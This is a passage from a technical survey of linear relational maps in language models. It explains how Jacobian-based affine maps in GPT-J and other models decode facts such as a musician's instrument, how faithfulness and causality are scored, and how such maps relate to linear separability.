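Hernandez and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 dimensions. To get a map for "plays the instrument", they wrote a prompt ending in "Miles Davis plays the" and put seven completed examples about other musicians before it. Without these examples, the model might continue with "role of" or "blues".

They record the vector s₀ at the last token of the subject after a chosen layer, layer 9 for this relation. The layer matters because later layers seem to replace facts about the subject with information for predicting the next word. For the sport an athlete plays, the map works well when s₀ comes from layers 7 to 17, then gets much worse. The drop disappears when the prompt lists only names and sports, so that the sport is the next word after the name.

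The method treats all computation after this point as one function, F. F(s) is the final hidden state at the end of the prompt when the vector s is placed at the subject's last token and the rest of the prompt stays the same. The Jacobian of F at s₀ is the matrix W whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes with input coordinate j. For GPT-J, W has about 16.8 million entries.

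Calculus then supplies the affine map. Close to s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

The constant b makes the map exact at s₀, so a correct prediction for Miles Davis is not evidence of linearity. Hernandez and colleagues repeat the calculation for eight subjects, each time using the other seven as examples in the prompt, and average the eight matrices and the eight constants. Eight was the most that fitted on their graphics card, but for most relations the results hardly improved beyond five. Rewording the prompt also made little difference. Four ways of asking for a country's capital gave maps that agreed with the model on 84 to 87 per cent of countries.

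Hernandez and colleagues state in an appendix the assumption under which averaging gives the right map. They write F(s) = Ws + b + ε(s) and assume that the error ε and its derivative both average to zero over subjects. F may then deviate from the affine map for individual subjects, but its average slope must equal W.

### A function of two numbers

A toy function shows what the derivative misses. Let the subject's vector have two coordinates and let

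F(s) = (tanh s₁, s₁·s₂)

where tanh is a curve that rises with slope 1 at zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1. At the point (0, 1), both rows of the Jacobian are (1, 0). F is zero there and so is Ws₀, which makes b zero as well. The map is therefore Ws = (s₁, s₁).

At (0.5, 1) the map gives (0.5, 0.5), and the true output is about (0.46, 0.5). At (0.5, 3) it still gives (0.5, 0.5), but the true output is about (0.46, 1.5). The map doesn't depend on s₂, the subject's second coordinate, because the derivative was taken at a point where s₁ is zero, and changing s₂ there has no effect on the product.

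Averaging shifts this error between subjects without removing it. If one also expands F at (1, 3) and averages the two results, the second output is 1.0 at (0.5, 3), where the true value is 1.5, and 0 at (0.5, 1), where the true value is 0.5. The map has improved for the first subject and worsened for the second, because no affine function of s₁ and s₂ equals their product. A transformer contains many such products, since attention multiplies its input vectors by weights that depend on those vectors.

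### Why the slope is too shallow

In practice the averaged W underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues compared the true change in F between pairs of subjects with the change that W predicts in the same direction. The true change was about 2.5 times as large for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times for countries and their capitals. They therefore multiply W by a constant β and use

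LRE(s) = βWs + b

They attribute the mismatch to layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged. The model normalises s before using it and normalises o before computing token scores, so a derivative may give the correct direction of a change but the wrong size.

A simplified version, N(x) = x/‖x‖, which only divides a vector by its length, shows how this can happen. Suppose the subjects are (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (1, 0), lengthening the vector does not change N(x), so the Jacobian has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). At (0, 1), it has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The average of the two Jacobians halves every vector. For the step from (1, 0) to (0, 1), it predicts a change of (−0.5, 0.5), while the true change is (−1, 1). The predicted change has the right direction but half the true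 size, which β = 2 corrects.

This can't be the whole explanation, because with eight subjects at right angles to one another, the average would fall short by only an eighth. It can fall further short when a function is flat at the subjects and steep between them. The slope of tanh is 0.07 at both −2 and 2, for example, but its average slope between them is 0.48, almost seven times as much. In either case the derivative of the error does not average out to zero, so the need for β is evidence against the assumption behind the averaging.

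Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain what β does to the prediction. They apply β inside the constant too, which gives

average over i of [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

where Jᵢ is the Jacobian at example subject sᵢ. The average of the F(sᵢ) is an anchor that is the same for every subject. Only the other term depends on whose instrument is in question. With β = 1 the anchor dominates, and the map returns much the same object for everybody. A larger β lets the differences between subjects change which token comes first. Multiplying the whole prediction by a constant would achieve nothing, because the ranking of the tokens would stay the same.

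Hernandez and colleagues use one β for each model. The map's average agreement with GPT-J over all relations was 17 per cent at β = 0, where every subject gets the same output. It rose to 43 per cent at β = 1 and 59 per cent at β = 2.25, the value they chose, then fell to 52 per cent at β = 5. The best value also depends on the data. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, settled on β = 7 for the same model with a different set of relations, and Rohweder and colleagues fit β separately for each relation. Adjusting β can't make a poor matrix good, but it does mean that the final map is partly fitted to the results rather than derived purely from the model.

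### Faithfulness

The map is useful only if it works for subjects that played no part in building it. Faithfulness is the share of such subjects for which

top token of LRE(s) = top token of F(s)

Applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding gives the top token for both the model and the map. The score ignores probabilities, so if the model gives "trumpet" 95 per cent and the map gives it 30 per cent, the two agree as long as every other token is lower in each.

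Hernandez and colleagues restrict the test to facts that the model gets right. Their dataset has 47 relations and 11,089 subject-object pairs, of which GPT-J answered about half correctly. On these pairs, a prediction matches the model's answer exactly when it is true. A high score therefore covers only the facts that the model answers correctly, which for the fathers of famous people is about 206 of 991 names.

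The score is also based only on the object's first token. This is harmless for 26 of the relations, because no two objects begin with the same token. But the 69 universities in the dataset have 37 different first tokens in GPT-J, and the 962 mothers have 380. Rohweder and colleagues found that their model, OLMo-3-7B, began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map can match that token without distinguishing the University of Chicago from the University of Oxford. Llama-13B splits years into single digits, so every president's year of birth in the dataset begins with the token "1". Hernandez and colleagues left the relations about years out of their results for that model.

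The score also depends on how researchers choose the layer. Rohweder and colleagues choose the layer and β that work best on the same subjects they then score, and they warn that the resulting faithfulness doesn't show how well the map would do on a separate test set.

### Running the map backwards

The causality score tests whether the map can also say how to change a subject. Suppose s is the vector for Miles Davis and o the final hidden state that yields "trumpet". For Cat Stevens, the model produces s′ and o′, which yields "guitar". If the map holds for both, subtracting one equation from the other gives

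o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

so the edit that should turn the trumpeter into a guitarist is Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)/β. Hernandez and colleagues found that edits of this size were too weak and dropped the division by β. They therefore test agreement with β = 2.25 and edits with β = 1, which means that the two scores do not evaluate exactly the same map.

In the toy case, W also has no inverse. Both its rows are (1, 0), so it discards s₂, and we can't tell from the output how much s₂ should change. A pseudoinverse, written W†, changes only the coordinates that affect W's output. Here its rows are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). For a move from the output (0, 0) at the subject (0, 1) to the target (0.46, 0.5), it gives Δs = (0.48, 0). Applying F to the edited subject gives about (0.45, 0.48), close to the target.

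A nearly singular matrix is worse for computing Δs than a singular one. Expanding F at (0.01, 1) changes the second row of W to (1, 0.01). W now has an ordinary inverse, but computing it involves dividing by a number near zero, and it gives Δs = (0.46, 3.8). The result is (0.43, 2.2), so the second output is more than four times its target. The curvature of tanh makes the two target coordinates differ by 0.04, and the inverse turns that difference into a large change in s₂.

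The remedy uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors vₖ are perpendicular input directions, the uₖ are perpendicular output directions, and the singular value σₖ is the factor by which W stretches the one into the other, in decreasing order. Inverting W means dividing by every σₖ, so the smallest ones, which are mostly noise, dominate the edit. The low-rank pseudoinverse keeps only the ρ largest:

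W† = v₁u₁ᵀ/σ₁ + … + v_ρu_ρᵀ/σ_ρ

With ρ = 1, it corrects the example above almost perfectly. Hernandez and colleagues choose ρ separately for each relation. In GPT-J, ρ ranges from 17 to 243 out of 4,096, and is 198 for instruments. Raising ρ beyond about 256 made edits less successful but left faithfulness unchanged. Predicting an object is less sensitive to the small singular values than editing is, because multiplying by W keeps their contribution small.

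To measure causality, Hernandez and colleagues replaced s with s + W†(o′ − o) and ran the full model. The causality score is the share of these edits after which the model's top prediction is the first token of the intended object. After one such edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". For an upper bound, they replaced s with s′. To check that the edit doesn't merely write the answer into the subject's position, they also tried inserting o′ or the unembedding row for "guitar".

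In GPT-J, the average causality score was 81 per cent, against 59 per cent for faithfulness. An edit only has to change one prediction, and the model's later layers still compute the output, whereas a faithful map has to replace those layers. Hernandez and colleagues also selected the layer and ρ that gave the highest causality score, which favours causality. With these settings, the two scores had a correlation of 0.84 across relations, which fell to 0.74 when they selected for faithfulness instead.

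### Other ways to estimate the map

Derivatives are only one source for W and b. The alternatives differ in what they fit and in what has to be true for them to work:

| Estimator | Prediction | What it is fitted to | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | s | Nothing | The subject's vector already has the form of the answer |
| Translation | s + b | The average of o − s | Every object lies at the same offset from its subject |
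| Regression | Ws + b | Pairs of s and o | The pairs are numerous enough to determine W |
| LRE | βWs + b | Derivatives at a few subjects | Slopes at those subjects hold between subjects, up to one constant factor |
| Matrix alone | Ws | The same derivatives | The relation needs no constant |
| Training on the prediction loss | Ws + b | Pairs of s and the object's first token | Only the predicted token has to be right, not the vector o |

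Hernandez and colleagues compared the first four, using eight examples for each of the fitted ones, and the LRE was the most faithful in every category of relation. The weak results of translation and identity are good evidence that the matrix is needed. The comparison with regression is less informative because infinitely many matrices fit eight pairs perfectly, as with any regression probe that has too few examples. A single Jacobian, by contrast, supplies a value for every entry of the matrix. Regression might match the LRE if it had hundreds of pairs, but many relations in the dataset don't have that many known facts.

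The matrix W alone is the closest counterpart to Paccanaro and Hinton's original proposal. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect it to fail, which is that a transformer's ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the input at which it was computed, does not reproduce the output. For tanh at 2, slope times input gives 0.14, while the true value is 0.96. Xia and Kalita nevertheless found that W alone matched GPT-J's top token almost as often as the full affine map for relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, though not for most other relations. Matching the top token evidently requires much less accuracy than matching the vector o.

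Another way to avoid derivatives is to divide each nonlinear function's output by its input. For tanh at 2, the output is about 0.96 and the ratio about 0.48, and multiplying the ratio by the input gives back the exact output. In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) use such ratios, together with fixed attention weights and normalisation factors, to write a whole transformer as one linear operation that is valid for a single prompt. They averaged these operations over three examples per relation in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. The averaged operation agreed with the model more often than an LRE did on most of the relations they tested. It is larger than an affine relational map because it links every position in the prompt to every other, and its memory requirements limited the experiments to models of about this size.

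The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), is not specific to any relation. It averages Jacobians over a thousand varied prompts and over all later positions in each, which gives one matrix per layer and no constant term. Applying the matrix to a hidden state gives words that the model is disposed to produce at some point, rather than the object of a particular relation.

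Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, train W and b directly. Their loss is

−log p(first token of the true object | Ws + b)

where p comes from applying the model's own output layer to Ws + b. Many different vectors give "trumpet" the highest score, and the training may settle on any of them, so a successful map need not resemble F. It is closer to a probe with one class for each possible object, and like a probe it can memorise its training examples. When Christ and colleagues trained maps for 79 relations together, the maps gave the right token for 42 per cent of new subjects on average. Always guessing the most common object would have scored 30 per cent. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, which calls the Jacobian approximation crude, also trains its maps, but on the model's own probabilities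 instead of the true answers.

Christ and colleagues also use the word "faithfulness", but for agreement with the true object rather than with the model. Even a perfect copy of the model would lose points for the facts the model gets wrong, unless those facts are removed first. They report an average of 41 per cent for maps built from Jacobians following Hernandez and colleagues, whose average for GPT-J was 59 per cent. Because the definitions differ, the gap is not evidence that either group built worse maps.

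## Which relations do affine maps reproduce, and what do they capture?

Affine maps reproduce a language model's answers well for about half of the relations in the best-known test. They work best for word forms, such as the comparative of an adjective, and for relations with few possible objects, such as the sport an athlete plays. They mostly fail when the object is a person's or company's name. Where they succeed, a map estimated for one relation often works for other relations with the same kind of object. Many maps therefore seem to extract a broad property of the subject, such as its country or gender.

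### Comparatives and chief executives

The 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues collected include 26 factual ones, 8 about common sense, 6 about language and 7 about stereotypes, such as the gender that people associate with an occupation. They report scores for 46 of them in GPT-J. This selection shows the range:

| Relation | Different objects in the dataset | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
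| Adjective and its comparative | 57 | 98 |
| Occupation and stereotypical gender | 2 | 98 |
| Verb and its past tense | 76 | 95 |
| Country and capital | 24 | 88 |
| Athlete and sport | 5 | 76 |
| Musician and instrument | 6 | 59 |
| Landmark and country | 91 | 36 |
| Company and headquarters | 163 | 21 |
| Pokémon and its evolved form | 44 | 15 |
| Person and mother | 962 | 14 |
| Company and chief executive | 287 | 6 |

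In 22 of the 46 relations (48 per cent), the map agreed with GPT-J on more than 60 per cent of new subjects. This is the share for which Hernandez and colleagues report robust maps. It depends on the threshold, since 31 relations pass at 50 per cent and only 10 reach 85 per cent. Mostly the same relations scored well in other models, with rank correlations with GPT-J's scores of 0.85 for GPT-2-XL and 0.71 for LLaMA-13B.

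The LRE did much worse when it started from the subject's token vectors, before the first layer. The early layers must therefore add information that the map needs, and the words in a name don't explain the results.

The relation between companies and their chief executives is the clearest failure. GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies, but no linear method matched it on more than 6 per cent of them, whichever layer and examples the researchers used. A match required only the first token of the answer, usually a first name. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, and that it uses a more complicated procedure spread over several layers.

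The number of possible answers matters. The 14 relations with at most ten different objects have an average faithfulness of 76 per cent, and the eight with 90 or more average 28 per cent. Guessing accounts for part of this difference, since it gets half of the answers right when there are only two genders. But the number of answers can't be the whole explanation. The map for past tenses is almost perfect with 76 different answers, while the map for Pokémon fails with only 44. A past tense follows from the verb, usually by a rule, whereas nothing about a company determines who runs it. How often a fact appears in the training data probably matters too.

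### Low scores that come from the estimator

A map built from derivatives may score low even when a good affine map exists, because the derivatives may not give the best one. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) instead trained their maps on far more than eight examples per relation, using 80 per cent of the subjects for training and the rest for testing. The target was the unembedding row of the object's first token, not the final hidden state.

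Ravfogel and colleagues tested the maps on T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and kept only the facts that each model knew. In three models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the maps ranked the right token first in the whole vocabulary for 53 to 55 per cent of new subjects. Always guessing the most common object would have scored 14 to 18 per cent. The result can't be compared directly with the 59 per cent average for GPT-J, because they used different relations and scored against the true object. But it shows that linear recall is not an artefact of the Jacobian method. It also suggests that more data alone won't turn the weaker relations into strong ones, since the maps missed almost half of the facts.

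For properties of whole sentences, the choice of estimator makes a larger difference. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* compares the LRE with probes trained on the model's own answer probabilities, using questions about a sentence's language, its tense, its truth, and whether it expressed an opinion. In the two models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the LRE came close to the trained probe only for truth. For tense, the trained probe predicted both models' answers with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) above 0.9, while the LRE failed. The two methods needed different prompts, which may explain some of the gap, but tense was clearly available to a linear readout even though the derivative-based LRE did not capture it.

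The paper also gives reasons to check the model's answers before interpreting a good fit. When asked about opinions, Gemma gave nearly the same answer for every sentence, so a map that returned a constant would have fitted well. Llama did slightly worse on that question than always guessing the more common class would have. A linear probe still predicted Llama's answers with an F1 score of 0.88, so a probe can reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

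### What the hidden state holds, and for how long

Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Davis" can't depend on the words "plays the" that follow it. But the completed examples earlier in the prompt could still influence the vector by indicating that the topic is instruments. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues applied their maps to hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject. The maps did about as well as before, so the vector for a musician apparently includes the instrument even when nothing in the prompt mentions instruments.

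Different maps can therefore extract different facts from one vector. Applied to the vector at the name of Bill Bradley, a former basketball player who became a US senator, the map for sports gives "basketball" and the map for universities gives "Princeton". Hernandez and colleagues call this use of the maps the attribute lens. They tested it on 11,891 prompts designed to make GPT-J repeat a falsehood, for example by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then starting the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer in 2 per cent of cases, while the maps, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave it in 54 per cent. When the prompt stated the falsehood once and added an instruction to repeat it exactly, the figures were 3 and 63 per cent. The maps can thus recover a fact about the subject that the model is not about to output.

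In later layers, however, the maps stop working, as the example of athletes and their sports showed. Hernandez and colleagues call this a "mode switch" and suggest that the later layers erase facts about the athlete to make room for predicting the next word. Their evidence is that faithfulness doesn't drop for the bare list of names and sports, where the next word is the sport itself.

That result fits another explanation equally well. In the ordinary prompt, the model has to copy the sport from the athlete's name to the end of the sentence. Once attention has done this, changing the vector at the name no longer affects the output, so the derivative shrinks even if that vector still contains the sport. In the list, the name is already at the end of the prompt, so nothing needs copying. Trained maps can help to separate the two explanations, because they don't depend on whether the model still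 uses the vector at the name. On T-REx, Ravfogel and colleagues' maps performed best at about 75 per cent of the model's depth and only slightly worse at the last layer. This is evidence against wholesale erasure, although they studied newer models than GPT-J.

The best layer also depends on the relation. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues got the best results for the gender of a first name from the token vectors themselves, for the language of a country from layer 1, and for past tenses from layer 11. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* reports similar variation across layers for sentences. Probes could detect language and tense in early layers, while truth and opinion were clearest in the middle layers.

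### Word forms without a constant

Xia and Kalita looked more closely at the relations between word forms. They adapted the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 categories of 50 word pairs each, and compared the full map βWs + b with the matrix alone, Ws. These are their average faithfulness scores for GPT-J:

| | Full affine map (%) | Matrix alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between word forms | 95 | 90 |
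| Other relations (meanings and facts) | 61 | 40 |

Removing the constant lowered the score only slightly for word forms but by a third for other relations. Maps that only added a vector failed on word forms, so these depend mostly on the matrix. Results were similar for Llama-7b, which was worth checking because GPT-J, unusually, runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer rather than one after the other.

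They also tested Llama-7b in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, with one relation for word forms (plurals) and one for facts (the typical colour of a thing). Across these languages, the matrix alone scored 56 per cent on plurals and the full map 68. On colours, the matrix alone scored 19 per cent, adding only the constant b to the subject's vector scored 45, and the full map scored 70. For colours, the constant may shift the output towards colour words in general, with the matrix then helping to pick one. Plurals don't need this shift, because most of the answer is already in the subject and the map has to keep the word and change its form.

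The score counts only the first token, so if "walked" begins with the same token as "walk", a map that repeats the subject counts as correct. Xia and Kalita therefore checked whether the matrix scored the correct form higher than the bare stem, and for word forms in GPT-J it consistently did. The contrast between word forms and facts is thus probably real. This doesn't show that the model itself multiplies by this matrix to form a plural, and they did not test whether edits based on the matrix change the model's output.

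### Rotations instead of affine maps

Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, propose a different kind of map for changes in grammar. They studied embedding models, which summarise a whole sentence in one vector, usually scaled to length 1. All such vectors lie on a sphere, and adding a fixed vector to one of them generally moves it off the sphere. Their method moves along the surface instead. Given the vector n of a plain sentence, it predicts the vector of the negated sentence as

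v = cos(θ)·n + sin(θ)·u(n)

where u(n) is a vector of length 1 at right angles to n. To find u(n) and the angle θ, they take training pairs of plain and negated sentences and rotate each pair so that the plain sentence points in a common reference direction. They average the changes between the two sentences and rotate the average back to n. The direction of the change depends on where the sentence starts, so the method is neither an affine map nor a single rotation of the whole space.

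For negation, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.79 across three embedding models and seven languages, including cases where the training and test languages differed. The method was also applied to conditional sentences and politeness. The cosine is hard to interpret on its own because a sentence and its negation share most of their words and may already have similar vectors. A prediction is useful only if it is closer to the target vector than the original sentence's vector is.

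This method is unlikely to replace affine maps for facts because its formula moves every vector by the same angle θ. If the vectors for two guitarists lie 50 and 70 degrees from the vector for "guitar", a matrix can map both to it, but no single θ can. Freenor and Alvarez did not test relations between subjects and objects.

### Trying every map on every relation

High faithfulness on new musicians shows that a map works for musicians. It doesn't show that the map is specific to the relation "plays the instrument". To find out how specific such maps are, Christ and colleagues applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. With k relations, the results fill a k × k table:

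F(j, l) = share of relation l's subjects for which map j gives the true object

If every map computed only its own relation, the scores would be high on the diagonal and close to zero elsewhere. The table for the original 47 relations looked mostly like this, but several scores off the diagonal exceeded 0.7. Most of those relations have little in common, so Christ and colleagues built a larger dataset of 79 relations, many of which they expected to share a property such as country, colour, gender or year.

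On the larger dataset, the high scores formed blocks. The maps for the gender associated with occupations, character traits and university degrees were interchangeable, with scores of around 0.65. The occupation map scored higher on character traits than the character-trait map did. Relations whose object is a country formed a second block, although their subjects include landmarks, cities and languages. Relations between opposites formed a third. Scores were zero between blocks with nothing in common. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

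The blocks did not always match what the researchers expected. The gender relations split into two blocks, one for occupations, traits and degrees and one for the names of actors, athletes and scientists. The age relations had nothing in common. Another block contained relations such as a theorem and the mathematician it is named after, where the answer is usually part of the subject, so the map only has to repeat it. Some overlaps came from spelling. The map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

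Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps are property extractors. On this view, the map for "food from country" reads off the country associated with the subject without representing anything about cuisine, and would do the same for a landmark.

### Forty-seven maps in under a million numbers

If maps share properties, one should be able to store them together in much less space. The 47 matrices for GPT-J have about 788 million entries in total. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, which builds each relation's matrix from shared parts. In the simpler of their two designs, the matrix for relation r is

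W_r = P · (c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + … + cₖTₖ) · Qᵀ

Qᵀ compresses the subject's 4,096 numbers into a short list, the small matrices T₁ to Tₖ transform this list, and P expands the result back to 4,096 numbers. All relations use the same P, Q and T matrices. Only the weights c₁ to cₖ differ, and the network computes them from a vector that represents the relation. With lists of 100 numbers and k = 8, the whole network has about 932,000 parameters.

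Networks with fewer than a million entries gave the true object more often than the 47 separate maps built from derivatives, which averaged 41 per cent. That comparison favours the networks, because they were trained on the true objects while each map was built from eight examples. The networks also did better than separate low-rank matrices that had the same training, which is a fairer comparison.

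Compression is weaker evidence for shared properties than it first appears, because the experiment used the original 47 relations, whose maps mostly can't replace one another. As Christ and colleagues point out, overlap in meaning can't explain all of the compression, so the maps must have other structure in common. Memorising could also explain a high score on the training facts, but small networks couldn't learn even those facts when the researchers gave every subject and object a random vector. The networks therefore depend on how the language model arranges its vectors.

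Accuracy on new subjects is a better measure of what the networks learned. Across the 79 relations, it averaged 42 per cent, against 30 per cent for guessing the most common object. The network beat guessing on 49 relations, but tied on 8 and did worse on 22. These scores, too, measure agreement with the true object rather than with GPT-J.

Christ and colleagues then tested the network on 20 relations left out of its training data, and it beat guessing on 15. It succeeded only where the new relation was so close to one in the training data that their maps were interchangeable, as the property account predicts. By contrast, a network they trained on arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3" gave the right answer in 96 per cent of cases when tested on additions and subtractions left out of training.

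### A property or a relation?

The cross-evaluation best distinguishes the two readings. A map that computes a specific relation should fail on a different kind of subject, while one that extracts a property should work on any subject that has the property. The maps for gender and country work on different kinds of subject, which fits the second reading. Faithfulness can't distinguish the readings, because a map for the country of a landmark gets the same score on landmarks under either one.

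Most of the pairs in these blocks have different subjects, though, and the property reading makes a stronger prediction when the subjects are the same. A watermelon is green outside and red inside, and a map that extracts only "colour" cannot distinguish between them. Christ and colleagues found that the maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit did about equally well on either relation, as the property reading predicts. But both scored only about 0.3, and there are few colours to choose from, so this is weak evidence. Capitals and largest cities would be a better test, if limited to countries such as Australia where they differ.

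The arithmetic result counts against the property reading as a general rule. "Plus 6" and "minus 3" apply to the same numbers and have the same kind of object, yet the first map has to turn 13 into 19 and the second has to turn it into 10. Affine maps can therefore be specific to a relation. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same in a small transformer trained on random facts. Each relation paired the same 4,096 subjects with the same 4,096 objects in a different random order, so there was no broad property for a map to capture. A separate linear map for each relation recovered the right objects almost perfectly from the subject's vector. When the researchers made the vectors too short to hold all the facts, 78 to 84 per cent of the model's errors were the right subject's objects for other relations.

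Both examples come from maps fitted to data in which relations share the same subjects and the same kind of object but have different answers. Few of the everyday relations in the 79-relation dataset overlap in this way. For most cities, "country" has only one sensible answer, so a map can produce it without being more specific. The property reading may therefore describe the relations researchers happened to choose as much as it describes language models.

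Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found a mixture of shared and specific structure in hierarchies, such as Osaka in Japan, Japan in Eastern Asia and Eastern Asia in Asia. They estimated a separate map for each level and each of five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Running a map backwards from a parent such as "Japan" gives a vector typical of its children. To classify a new item, they picked the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the item's hidden state. They tested the maps on branches left out of training. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

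In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent in 52 per cent of cases for research topics and up to 93 per cent for organisations. Using the average of the children's own hidden states as the parent's vector gave only 29 to 47 per cent. The method worked best when the inverted matrix kept about 150 to 250 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. But the maps for successive levels were not always consistent. For example, one predicted chain placed the dolphin correctly among the cetaceans and then, a level higher, among the fish.

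Maps from one domain often remained fairly accurate when applied to another, but using them to edit the hidden state mostly failed to change the model's answer. The input directions the matrices used also overlapped less between domains than within one. Sakata and colleagues infer that the features that affect predictions are specific to a domain, even if hierarchies have a similar overall shape across domains. The accuracy figures probably overstate how much the maps share, because the parents' vectors still have to come from the new domain, so the matrix from the original domain only needs to make parents and children comparable.

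If subject vectors hold many properties at once, something else must determine which one the model outputs. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recognise which of several relations a text expresses, using what each attention head adds to the hidden state just before the model outputs the object. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, the probes were right in 91 per cent of cases in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell to 65 per cent when the probes could use only the part of this input that came from the first entity, usually the subject. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from the other words, as one would expect if the subject's vector is the same whatever the question.

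Some relations were much easier to recognise than others. In a harder test with 16 relations, the F1 score was 99 per cent for a star's constellation and 40 per cent for "part of". The probes were less precise for relations with many possible objects in Wikidata, and for those whose subjects and objects are also linked in several other ways. Popovič and Färber suggest that a model may store several relations between the same two things along overlapping directions, which would make the relations hard for a linear probe to separate. Because they tested only 16 relations, they treat this as one of several possible explanations.

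The same explanation may not account for the failures of affine maps, although these are also worse for relations with many objects. A relation that is easy to recognise need not have a good affine map. The probes recognised constellations almost perfectly in Llama, but the affine map for constellations had a faithfulness of only 41 per cent in the GPT-J experiments of Hernandez and colleagues.

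## Does passing one test of linearity mean passing another?

Exact linear decoding and an accurate affine relational map each generally imply linear separability, but the reverse inferences fail or need extra conditions. If a linear formula gives a value exactly, then for every threshold, some hyperplane separates the hidden states with values above it from those with values below it. If an affine relational map always gives the right object, then for any two objects, some hyperplane separates the subjects that map to one from the subjects that map to the other.

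These implications are trivial on small samples, because all the claims are true there. When there are no more examples than dimensions, a hyperplane can fit any labels, a linear formula can fit any values, and an affine map can fit any target vectors. The implications therefore matter only for claims about examples outside the sample used for fitting.

### Thresholds and values

Suppose w·h + b equals a person's birth year exactly. Then w·h + b − 1900 is positive for everybody born after 1900 and negative for everybody born before, so the same vector w separates the two groups. A different threshold changes only the constant. If the formula can be wrong by up to five years, somebody born in 1890 still always lands on the correct side of 1900, but somebody born in 1897 may not.

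In the other direction, separability at every threshold doesn't require the hyperplanes to be parallel or evenly spaced. On the weekday circle they point in different directions. The day's number is still recoverable from six such lines, by counting how many of them the hidden state lies beyond: none for Monday, all six for Sunday. For any whole number z that starts at zero,

z = number of thresholds c for which w_c·h + b_c > 0

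If a hyperplane separates the hidden states at each threshold of a value, a small nonlinear network can decode the value by counting how many of these hyperplanes have the hidden state on their higher-value side. Counting is nonlinear because each hyperplane contributes 0 or 1, however far the hidden state is from it. Separability at every threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear formula can decode the value.

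A sufficiently precise linear decoder can also pick one answer out of many. Let ẑ be the decoded year, and give each candidate year y the score

y·ẑ − y²/2

For a fixed year y, the score ẑy − y²/2 is a linear function of the hidden state plus a constant. It equals ẑ²/2 − (ẑ − y)²/2, so the year closest to the decoder's estimate ẑ gets the highest score. A decoder that is always within half a year of the truth therefore gives a linear classifier that picks the correct year. The birth-year regressions described earlier are far too imprecise for that.

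### From an affine map to hyperplanes

Leave the model's final normalisation aside for the moment. An affine relational map gives token t the score uₜ·(Ws + b), where uₜ is the token's row of the unembedding. It therefore ranks "trumpet" above "guitar" exactly when

(u_trumpet − u_guitar)·(Ws + b) > 0

Multiplying out turns this into w·s + c > 0, with

w = Wᵀ(u_trumpet − u_guitar) and c = (u_trumpet − u_guitar)·b

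This is a hyperplane in the space of the subjects' hidden states, and it can be found without training a probe. Among the musicians for whom the map gives the right answer, it separates every trumpeter from every guitarist. The six instruments in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues form 15 pairs, so one map defines 15 hyperplanes.

An affine map can identify every musician's instrument correctly even if no hyperplane separates guitarists from everybody else. Suppose the hidden state is a single number s, and the map gives tuba the score −s, guitar the score 1 and trumpet the score s. Guitar scores highest when s is between −1 and 1, tuba when s is below −1, and trumpet when s is above 1. If the musicians include players of all three instruments, the map can be right about every one of them, but no single threshold on s separates the guitarists from the others.

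An affine map makes each object's region convex, so if it gives "guitar" for two hidden states, it gives "guitar" for every point on the line between them. An XOR arrangement, with trumpeters at two opposite corners of a square and guitarists at the other two, therefore rules out a faithful affine map, however researchers estimate it, so failing a test of linear separability is more informative here than passing one.

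*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result for probabilities. The affine map only has to be correct within a chosen subspace of the output space. If that subspace contains the differences between the unembedding rows of all the possible answers, then a linear probe on the subject's hidden state reproduces the model's relative probabilities for those answers. The probe's vector for answer t is Wᵀuₜ and its constant is b·uₜ. The paper's definition covers every possible text, so an experiment on musicians can refute a claim that the definition is met but can't establish it.

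### From a classifier back to a map

Now suppose a researcher has trained a linear classifier that gives each of k objects a score vₜ·s + cₜ. An affine map with the same scores has to satisfy

UW = V and Ub = c

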